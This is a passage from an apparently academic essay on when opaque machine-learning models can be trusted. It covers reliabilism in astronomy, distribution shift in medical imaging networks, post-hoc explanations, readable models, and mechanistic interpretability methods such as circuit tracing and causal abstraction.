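Astronomers may soon put computational reliabilism into practice. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to resolve details almost as well as a single dish the size of the Earth. But the telescopes sample only a small part of the signal, so very different images fit the same data. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. This work is slow. The 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2017, and an image from the 2018 data followed only in 2024. Machine learning could speed up the process.

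Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers could trust an opaque method much as they trust an instrument. They refer to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who pointed out in 1983 that biologists trusted microscopes without knowing much optics. Biologists could look at tiny grids whose pattern they already knew, and could see the same structures in cells with microscopes that work on different physical principles. Doboszewski and Elder propose similar conditions for algorithms:

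- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that their own choices may introduce.
- They first test the algorithm in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- In a new domain, they trust its results only if independent methods agree.

A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive shows how this can work. First, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails. Kruk and colleagues (2022) trained a network on these classifications, and it picked out 2,487 further candidates, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because people could look at each candidate. The checking was essential, since about a third of the candidates remained unconfirmed.

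Doboszewski and Elder are stricter about PRIMO, a machine learning method that has produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original 2019 image. PRIMO is not a deep network, but it learned what black holes look like from 30,720 simulated snapshots. The extra sharpness comes from the simulations, since the telescopes can't resolve such fine detail. No independent method can currently check this detail, so Doboszewski and Elder don't think astronomers should draw conclusions from it. Even agreement between PRIMO and the 2019 image would be weak evidence, because the simulations assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the earlier results.

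Doboszewski and Elder conclude that there is little need to make such methods explainable where their conditions hold. The argument is convincing for astronomy, where slower methods provide a check and a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. But networks differ from microscopes because physicists can use optics to predict where a microscope will fail, and nobody has a comparable theory for a trained network. Doboszewski and Elder themselves describe a system that could estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10 per cent from a single simulated galaxy. When Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) gave it galaxies from a different simulation program, it failed, and its opacity made it hard to tell what it had learned.

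### A network that moves to another hospital

The same thing can happen when a hospital buys a network from elsewhere. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays but responds only to a small mark that portable X-ray machines leave on the image. At the first hospital, staff use the portable machine mainly for very ill patients, and the mark matches the diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases. At the second, they use it for anyone in certain wards, and the mark matches the diagnosis in only 50 per cent of cases, so the network is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

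| Check before the second hospital uses the network | Result | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of the program | It calculates as intended | No |
| Validation on new patients at the first hospital | About 95% correct | No |
| History of use at the first hospital | About 95% correct | No |
| Robustness analysis | Depends on what researchers vary | Only if they vary the mark |
| Expert knowledge | Most diagnoses look sensible | Only if an expert suspects the mark |
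| Validation on patients at the second hospital | About 50% correct | Yes |
| Heat map of the network's response | Highlights the mark, if it is faithful | Yes, if someone understands what the mark is |

After using the network on 10,000 patients, doctors at the first hospital would know its accuracy there to within half a percentage point but would still know nothing about its accuracy elsewhere. A small trial at the second hospital would be enough to show whether the network works there. Suppose the hospital tries it on 20 patients with confirmed diagnoses and accepts it if it gets at least 17 right. A network with 95 per cent accuracy would pass about 98 per cent of such trials, while one with 50 per cent accuracy would pass about one in 800.

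Durán and Jongsma can therefore deal with this case if they require validation wherever doctors use the network. They accept that reliability varies between institutions and mention IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Knoks and Raleigh suggest that a track record is safer to rely on for standardised scans of a single organ, because new inputs will resemble old ones. But chest X-rays are fairly standardised, and the mark would still be a problem. Knoks and Raleigh also point out that it is unclear which conditions a robustness analysis of a network should vary.

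An explanation has two advantages over a local trial. Every hospital can learn of the problem from it at once, before any of them has collected data. It can also reveal the problem if the mark happens to match the diagnosis at the second hospital too. The network would then pass the trial and fail later, when the hospital bought new machines. In a 2021 study cited in *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, 2025), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease. They warned that tests at other hospitals may not expose such shortcuts, because the shortcuts sometimes work there as well.

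But the second hospital could not learn from an explanation that accuracy will fall to 50 per cent, because that depends on how its staff use their machines. The explanation may also fail to reveal the cue. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that several kinds of post-hoc explanation were ineffective at revealing misleading cues users didn't already know about, especially cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Schirris says that researchers lack good ways to falsify explanations, and that this limits how useful explanations are for finding unwanted behaviour.

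Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that assessing a system's reliability requires considering who uses it and what is at stake. They add that if reliability is to guide action, the people who act need reasons available to them, which usually requires institutions that divide up the work of checking. A doctor at the second hospital can't run the trial of 20 patients during a consultation, so she needs to know that someone has run it there and what it found.

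### Whether people notice a bad network

The husky and wolf experiment of 2016 is still the best-known evidence that explanations help people notice such faults. Far fewer students trusted the classifier after they saw that it relied on snow. But the same students answered before and after, with no comparison group, so some may have changed their minds just because the researchers asked again. The researchers also used only a deliberately bad classifier, so the experiment couldn't show whether explanations help people tell bad classifiers from good ones or merely make them more suspicious.

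A larger study in medicine was less encouraging. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when heat maps accompanied it. The difference between these two drops is small enough to be due to chance. A busy clinician may not recognise a suspicious heat map, whereas it takes no training to see that snow isn't part of a wolf.

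### Requiring reliability or requiring readable models

Babic and colleagues argue that explanations of medical AI give doctors only ersatz understanding, and conclude that regulators should require reliable performance instead. Knoks and Raleigh report that Babic and colleagues also worry that a duty to explain would discourage developers from using more complex and accurate networks. The example of the two hospitals supports the proposal only if regulators ask for evidence from the places where doctors will use a network, and for continued monitoring after that, because one impressive trial at the developer's own hospital would not be enough.

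Rudin agrees that explanations of opaque models are a poor basis for trust, but she concludes instead that developers should use models people can read from the start when decisions are high-stakes. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial program that ProPublica investigated. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain important decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

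She expects readable models to do well because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Whether this holds varies by field. Doboszewski and Elder cite physicists who expect neural networks to outperform readable models at the Large Hadron Collider, and astronomers who found readable models nearly as good for cataloguing star clusters. They add that readable models take more expert work to build. Durán and Jongsma wonder whether insisting on them would defeat the purpose of using AI.

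A readable model would have made the fault at the first hospital obvious, because one of its rules would have been "if the picture has the mark, predict pneumonia". But a model can only have such a rule if its inputs are things people have names for, such as a mark, an age or a number of offences. The inputs to an image network are pixels, and a readable rule about single pixels would be useless. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of pictures from the training set. The network might show that it matched the bird's head with the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow. A viewer can see which two patches the network matched, but can't tell from the patches alone whether it matched them for their colour, their shape or the blur behind them.

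## Mechanistic models of what happens inside a network

LIME, SHAP and similar methods show how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the calculation that turns those inputs into outputs. They look for parts of a trained network that perform recognisable functions and try to work out how these parts together produce the output.

Two networks can behave identically and still work differently. The bank's network in the first loan example multiplies an applicant's income by her repayment record, and it could do so in at least two ways:

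By squaring: x₁·x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4

By logarithms: x₁·x₂ = exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂)

The network that squares and the network that uses logarithms both give a score of 0.40 to the applicant with an income of 0.8 and a record of 0.5, and they agree for every applicant whose income and record are above zero. LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals would therefore give the same results for both. An engineer who can change values inside the networks could tell them apart. If she holds the square of the sum at 1 instead of 1.69, the squaring network's score falls to about 0.23. She can't make the same change in the other network because it doesn't compute that square.

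### Networks as mechanisms

One of the four accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues considered comes from the new mechanists, who define a mechanism as parts and activities organized so that together they produce some phenomenon. To explain how blood circulates, for example, a biologist describes the heart's chambers and valves, what each does and how they fit together.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that researchers should explain networks in the same way, with three procedures that new mechanists describe in biology:

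- Decomposition: divide the system into parts, or its task into simpler tasks.
- Localization: find out which part performs which task.
- Recomposition: build a working model from the parts and see whether it produces the phenomenon.

He builds on *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, who think researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, coordinating their methods to work out a network's functional organization. They think isolated techniques can't provide an understanding of the whole network. They also connect the search for parts with Humphreys's definition of opacity. A single neuron does simple arithmetic that reveals little about the network's behaviour, so the epistemically relevant elements are more likely to be larger patterns that sustain the behaviour.

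Rabiza's main example is a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They examined InceptionV1, an image network in which some neurons respond to curves. They sorted the neurons of its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the weights that connect the families to the curve detectors. They found that simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into curves. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this scheme. The handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones to the same artificial images.

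A working copy shows that a scheme *can* produce the phenomenon, which makes it a how-possibly explanation. A handmade multiplier that used logarithms wouldn't show that the bank's network uses them. Cammarata and colleagues have a stronger case because they also examined the connections in InceptionV1 itself.

Individual neurons often make poor parts for a mechanistic model because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of neurons. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, and an evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. But the researchers chose the number of features, and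 while a small set gave a coarse, clear picture of the model, a larger set revealed finer distinctions.

Páez said that the only genuine mechanism in an AI system is its hardware. Rabiza considers a similar objection. Strict new mechanists want every relevant part described, down to the physical level, but computers usually run a network as a series of matrix calculations, so its neurons aren't separate physical things. He replies that an account of a network's functional parts is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits physical details. He also borrows the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's comparison with a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. These parts explain what the machine computes even if nobody builds one. Rabiza's answer is sufficient for most purposes, because changing a stored activation changes the output on any chip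 that runs the network properly, and people who ask why a network gave an output want to know about dependencies of this kind.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

Rabiza defends treating networks *as if* they were mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a bolder claim. They hold that a network that generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the structure it acquired during training. They call this the "ur-explanation" and think researchers should try to extract it. In their definition, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to be:

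- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not a larger product built around it, such as a chatbot that can also use other software.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist. An explanation that uses idealizations to make something predictable may be useful without being ontic.
- Causal-mechanistic: it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions something real but describes no steps.
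- Falsifiable: tests could show that it is wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations. If the bank's network multiplies by squaring, an explanation in terms of logarithms is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

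The ontic condition seems to exclude explanations that, like Fleisher's, rely on idealization. But it is hard to apply strictly, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be much shorter than the network and accept that the right degree of precision depends on what people need. A short explanation doesn't have to misrepresent anything. A diagram of 20 units out of a million can leave out the rest, and becomes an idealization only when someone uses it as if the rest did nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder relies on the theory that a network represents features linearly and that few of them are active at once. If the theory is wrong about a network, the features may be products of the method, in which case an explanation that mentions them isn't ontic, even if it is useful.

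### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a method that involves a good deal of modelling. It applies to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The layers of a language model contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position. The method has these steps:

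1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the neuron blocks. It consists of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the neuron blocks. The result is the replacement model.
3. Choose a prompt and fix the attention patterns at the values they have in the original model. Then calculate how far the transcoder's imitation of each block is from the block's true output, and add the difference back as an error term.
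4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Drop the weak contributions, group similar features and draw the rest as a graph.
5. Test the graph by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features' activity with that of California features, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, at least partly, because the replacement would not have affected a direct association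 between Dallas and Austin.

The error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for the chosen prompt, however poor the transcoder is. If a block's output is 7.0 and the features supply 6.2, the error term is 0.8; if a useless transcoder supplied 1.0, the error term would simply be 6.0. A more informative test omits the error terms and lets the replacement model calculate its own attention patterns. In such a test on an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original in about half of cases. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

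Some parts of a traced graph are idealizations, while others are claims about the language model that tests could refute.

| Part of the graph | Status |
|---|---|
| Fixed attention patterns | Idealization: in the language model, they can change when features change |
| Dropped contributions | Idealization: treats small effects as if they were zero |
| Error terms | Correct in size for this prompt, but unexplained |
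| Features | Claim: the language model carries this information in its activations |
| Links between features | Claim: changing one feature would change the other |

The error terms partly address Knoks and Raleigh's worry that nobody knows what an explanation of a network leaves out. Unlike LIME's users, researchers can calculate how much the features miss in each layer for a given prompt, but they still don't know what the missing part does. The graph also treats the error terms as constants, although the corresponding parts of the language model may change when someone alters a feature. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, an unexplained error term is a gap in the causal chain, so few traced graphs would fully qualify as mechanistic explanations.

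Fixing the attention patterns makes the contributions linear, but it leaves out why the model attended to one word and not another, which for some prompts is most of what people want to know. Anthropic researchers extended the method to attention later in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic risk that the transcoder may approximate the blocks' outputs through a different computation from the language model's. It would then resemble the explanation of a squaring network in terms of logarithms. Because of this risk, the tests on the original model matter more than the rate of agreement.

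Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form states that people can understand most of what is important for the behaviour of neural networks. They give no argument for it and invite others to find one. Success on a quarter of prompts gives it little support but doesn't refute it, since better methods may succeed on the rest.

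### Causal abstraction

The Dallas experiment tested one link in one graph. A theory called causal abstraction turns such tests into a general standard for explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for the field and says researchers should avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's inner workings.

The theory of causal abstraction compares a network with a high-level model, an algorithm whose variables have meanings people can state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Researchers usually check this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input but replace the activation of some part with the value it has for a second input. They do the same with the matching variable in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Interchange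 intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the outputs agree.

The earlier "exclusive or" network, with u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the output u₁ − 2u₂, is small enough to check by hand. An output above 0.5 counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The proposed algorithm calculates whether at least one input is 1 ("either") and whether both are ("both"), and outputs 1 if "either" is true and "both" is false. The proposal matches "either" with u₁ and "both" with u₂.

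| Input | Swap | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | u₂ from (1, 1) | −1, counts as 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | u₂ from (1, 0) | 2, counts as 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | u₁ from (1, 1) | 2, counts as 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | u₁ from (0, 0) | −2, counts as 0 | 0 |

All the other swaps agree too, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. Swaps can also rule an algorithm out. The algorithm "the first input but not the second, or the second but not the first" gives the right output for every input, but it distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1). The hidden units have the same values for both, so swapping them can't reproduce the algorithm's behaviour.

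Even here, the swaps don't single out one algorithm. The unit u₁ can have the values 0, 1 and 2, so one could also say that it counts how many inputs are 1, and an algorithm with that variable passes every swap too. This ambiguity is harmless because the count determines whether at least one input is 1, but in other cases it is less harmless.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations.

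They began with circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections, and found 85 that compute "exclusive or" perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that are consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, in a total of 159 places.

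As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the explanation with the fewest parts didn't narrow the options to one.

Some of these explanations may be true together. A network with spare units can contain two circuits that are each enough to produce the right output. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, so their totals probably overstate the disagreement. Redundancy doesn't reconcile two interpretations that assign different gates to the same units of the same circuit.

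Computing only "exclusive or" also leaves room for many explanations, since there are just four basic inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. This shows that the problem can persist with more complex data, but those layers were only three units wide, so it doesn't show how bad the problem is in a large network. The researchers accept that language models may be different but say that somebody would have to show why.

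### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

A large network may spread a variable over many units. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced a method in which researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. The conversion into new coordinates is called an alignment map, and a computer searches for the map that gives the highest interchange accuracy. Geiger and colleagues used rotations, and so assumed that the network represents each variable linearly, along certain directions in activation space.

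The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, the interchange test is trivial, because any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

- People could list the possible inputs one by one, as they could list all finite texts.
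- Each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every possible output can be reached from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies on the fact that if a layer's activations contain all the information about the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them, calculate the algorithm's variable and store it as one of the new coordinates. After a swap, the map can convert the coordinates back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The accuracy is then perfect, but the algorithm's calculation takes place in the map. The theorem doesn't apply to the small "exclusive or" network because its hidden layer doesn't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1).

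Hilary Putnam similarly argued in 1988 that if people may pair physical states with computational states however they like, even a rock carries out every program of a certain simple kind. Knoks and Raleigh's complaint that isomorphisms are too easy to find also applies here.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. In one experiment, a small network took two pairs of inputs and judged whether the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately for a match fitted the early layers much better than the third. With flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. Flexible maps even achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

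Another experiment used the Pythia language models. The models read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody. The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible maps, it matched untrained models of every size perfectly, although a model with random weights can't do the task. For the largest model, an especially flexible map gave almost perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

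These maps worked on test sentences that were not used to find them. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the variable.

### Several models or one

One reply to these results is that different explanations may be legitimate for different purposes, like the chemists' two theories of bonding. Méloux and colleagues point out that they kept both the purpose and the method of simplifying fixed, so the reply doesn't cover their case. A pragmatist would have to make the stronger claim that any explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar when they describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions.

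This may be enough for an engineer who only wants to steer a network's behaviour, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the network will do in new circumstances. Unlike Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions in every case, two incompatible accounts of a network may make the same predictions only for the inputs and swaps that researchers have tried.

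Another reply is to add constraints so that fewer explanations pass. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that what we want from computational explanations should determine which maps we allow, and that such explanations typically involve representations. It reports that researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. This gives some support to allowing only linear maps, though researchers have mostly looked with linear methods, which would tend to miss non-linear representations.

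Sutter and colleagues' results also favour linear maps to some extent. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines people towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

Linear maps aren't entirely safe either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can exploit a neuron that has no effect on the network's behaviour. A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how. Suppose a language model stores the number of a sentence's subject in one neuron (−1 for singular, 1 for plural) and its gender in another (−2 for masculine, 2 for feminine). Later layers use only the number neuron, to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Now a researcher swaps activations along the diagonal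 direction between the two neurons. The sentence has a singular masculine subject and the replacement comes from one with a singular feminine subject:

- Original state: (−1, −2)
- State that supplies the replacement: (−1, 2)
- Difference: (0, 4), of which the part along the diagonal is (2, 2)
- State after the swap: (−1, −2) + (2, 2) = (1, 0)

The number neuron now has the value for a plural, so the verb becomes plural. In ordinary use the subject's gender never controls the verb, but the swap makes it look as if it does. The swap produced a state that never occurs with real sentences, because the gender neuron is never at 0. LIME has the same problem with altered photographs, and a researcher can reduce it in a similar way, by checking whether the altered activations resemble those that real inputs cause.

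Researchers can also compare the trained network with an untrained copy. If an algorithm fits both equally well, the fit is not evidence of what the network learned. Together with a test on new names or new images, this comparison would expose many maps that compute the algorithm themselves. Méloux and colleagues also recommend accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

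Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has just one ur-explanation, and that researchers can have good reason to believe they have found it. They adapt the no miracles argument to such explanations:

1. A certain explanation successfully predicts the network's activations at every layer, and interventions show that these activations are representations.
2. This success would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't come close to the ur-explanation.
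3. So the explanation probably does come close to it.

Premise 2 is doubtful because Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that pass demanding tests, and Sutter and colleagues show that a flexible map can make a test easy to pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that they require more than those tests do. Interchange accuracy depends only on the final output, and the logic gates in the small networks had to fit only a division of the activations into zeros and ones. Requiring an explanation to predict the actual activations in each layer would rule out many rivals.

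A complete record of a network's calculation is the only explanation certain to predict exactly everything the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and say it is usually a poor one because it is neither short nor illuminating. Anyone who wants a shorter account has to decide which differences to ignore, and different decisions may rule out different explanations.

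### Idealization inside the network

Looking inside a network therefore still involves the problems of idealization, but they arise in different choices. LIME users choose how to alter the input and how many features to show. Researchers who trace circuits choose how many features to extract, which contributions to drop and what to hold fixed, and those who test an algorithm choose which maps to allow. A bad choice can hide a pattern in the network or, as in the verb example, make one appear that isn't there.

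Researchers can test more by looking inside a network. For the hospital network that relied on the mark from portable X-ray machines, a traced graph might include a feature for the mark even if nobody suspected that the network used it. An engineer could then switch the feature off in the network and see which diagnoses change. She would still have to look at the X-rays that activate the feature to recognise what it responds to.

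Rabiza warns that some features may be too subtle for people to recognise, and that following a mechanistic explanation takes technical skill. He suggests giving people without that skill simplified descriptions of the mechanism. A patient would then receive a simplified account of a graph that already simplifies the network. The patient would be no better able to tell what the account leaves out than a loan applicant given a bar chart from LIME.

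## From an explanation of the network to a claim about the world

Many scientists explain a network because they want to learn about the thing it predicts. A biologist trains a network to recognise diseased tissue, finds out which features it relies on, and hopes that these features will teach her something about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list recent examples from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics and several other fields. They describe the reasoning as a chain:

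1. The explanation model *g* correctly describes the network *h*.
2. The network *h* correctly predicts the phenomenon *f*.
3. So *g* reveals the structure of *f*.

They use "structure" to mean the causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation of the phenomenon, as opposed to regularities that merely help predict it. They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true.

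### A harmless pigment

Suppose that a parasite makes people ill and also releases a harmless pigment into their blood. Everyone with the parasite has both the pigment and the illness, and nobody else has either. Hospitals measure the pigment but have no test for the parasite. A network trained on their blood tests learns to predict illness whenever the pigment is present. With 1 for yes and 0 for no:

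pigment = parasite

illness = parasite

h = pigment

The network's output is correct for every patient, and the explanation "the output depends only on the pigment" is exactly true of the network. A doctor who took it as an explanation of the illness would try to treat the illness by removing the pigment.

| Patient | Parasite | Pigment | Illness | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
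| After a filter removes the pigment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After a drug kills the parasite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering the blood leaves the patient sick but makes the network predict that the patient is healthy, which is the network's first error.

Oh and Jin explain that checks of reliability and faithfulness miss such a mistake because neither takes the structure of the phenomenon as an input. If the hospitals could also detect the parasite, a network that used the parasite would make the same predictions and get the same score as the one that uses the pigment.

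### How far agreement can go

In an appendix, Oh and Jin discuss three cases, in each of which the network agrees with the phenomenon more widely than in the last. The first involves networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. These networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The explanation was therefore faithful to the networks, but the markers predicted the disease only because the images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

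Oh and Jin next consider a misleading feature that, like the pigment, correlates with the disease in every population researchers can test. Their own example is the way patients lie or stand for the X-ray. More data won't expose the feature unless it comes from a population where the feature and the disease don't match. Researchers need a patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person. They can create such a case by altering an image, or look for a ward where staff position everyone alike. Either way, they have to know something about the disease or the hospital that neither the network nor its explanation provides.

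Finally, Oh and Jin suppose that the network agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no misleading feature. It may still reach its answers by a different process from the one that produces the phenomenon. A falling stone, for example, covers 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of distance in four equal intervals, or 16 in all. One network might add these numbers, while another might multiply 4 by 4. Both are always right, and a faithful explanation of either would describe its calculation correctly, but only the addition follows the stone's fall interval by interval.

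This last case shows less than Oh and Jin suggest. If a network agrees with the phenomenon even when somebody deliberately changes an input, people can use it to predict the effect of that change. Oh and Jin count such counterfactual information as part of the structure. A network of this kind would still predict illness for the patient with filtered blood, so it couldn't rely on the pigment alone. People still wouldn't know how the inputs bring about the outcome. Oh and Jin can reply that people would have to intervene in the phenomenon to learn that the network agreed this widely, and the interventions would then be the evidence.

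### Whether a lucky match is enough

Scientists could try to avoid the problem by building causal knowledge into a network, so that its parts must match those of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin answer that the scientists would then get back their own assumptions. The assumptions also fix only the main steps, not how the network carries out each one. Both objections also apply to Kieval's proposal that scientists build theoretical knowledge into a network's architecture.

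Oh and Jin also consider a scientist whose network happens to share the phenomenon's structure. Her belief is true, but she would have had the same evidence if the structures had differed. They conclude that she is merely lucky, because evidence she would have had either way can't justify her belief.

This is too high a standard for evidence. A smoke alarm makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a fire, but it still gives people good reason to suspect a fire if toast rarely sets it off. Similarly, the strength of the evidence from passing both checks depends on what proportion of the networks that pass work in the same way as the phenomenon. If nine in ten did, passing would be good evidence of a shared structure. Oh and Jin, following Sullivan, say that networks ordinarily track their targets by other means. That is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing many networks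 with phenomena whose structure is known.

### Strong and weak readings of the chain

Oh and Jin reject what they call the strong reading, on which the chain supports how-actually claims. On that reading, if a faithful explanation shows that a reliable network works by way of some feature, the phenomenon works by way of that feature too. On the weak reading, the chain supports only how-possibly claims, hypotheses worth investigating, or some objectual understanding of the phenomenon. They accept this reading if the hypothesis fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems of known structure, or can be tested against the phenomenon.

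The last of these alternatives is easy to meet. "The pigment causes the illness" meets it, and was a reasonable hypothesis until somebody filtered a patient's blood. The weak reading therefore allows false hypotheses, as it should, but it doesn't help scientists decide which hypotheses to test first.

### Learning about associations

A claim can be about the world without being about causes. For example, it is true of the patients, not just of the network, that everyone with the pigment is ill. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) show how scientists can draw such conclusions from a network and estimate the uncertainty of those conclusions.

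Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a network's individual weights represent nothing, but argue that the network as a whole can represent something. Engineers who train a network to minimise its squared error are trying to approximate a known statistical quantity, the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. A method that calculates a property of this average from the network therefore estimates a property of the phenomenon. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a method a property descriptor.

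Their example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She trains a network to predict students' mathematics grades from everything known about them, and proceeds in five steps:

1. She states her question precisely: what is the average mathematics grade of students with a given grade in Portuguese?
2. She checks that an ideal network could answer it. It could, given information about what else is true of students with that grade.
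3. She chooses a suitable method, which is to average the network's predictions over students with that grade.
4. She calculates the averages from her data.
5. She estimates the error that comes from the imperfect network and from the limited data.

With Y for the mathematics grade, P for the Portuguese grade, X for all the inputs including P, and m for the ideal network, the third step relies on the identity

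E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P]

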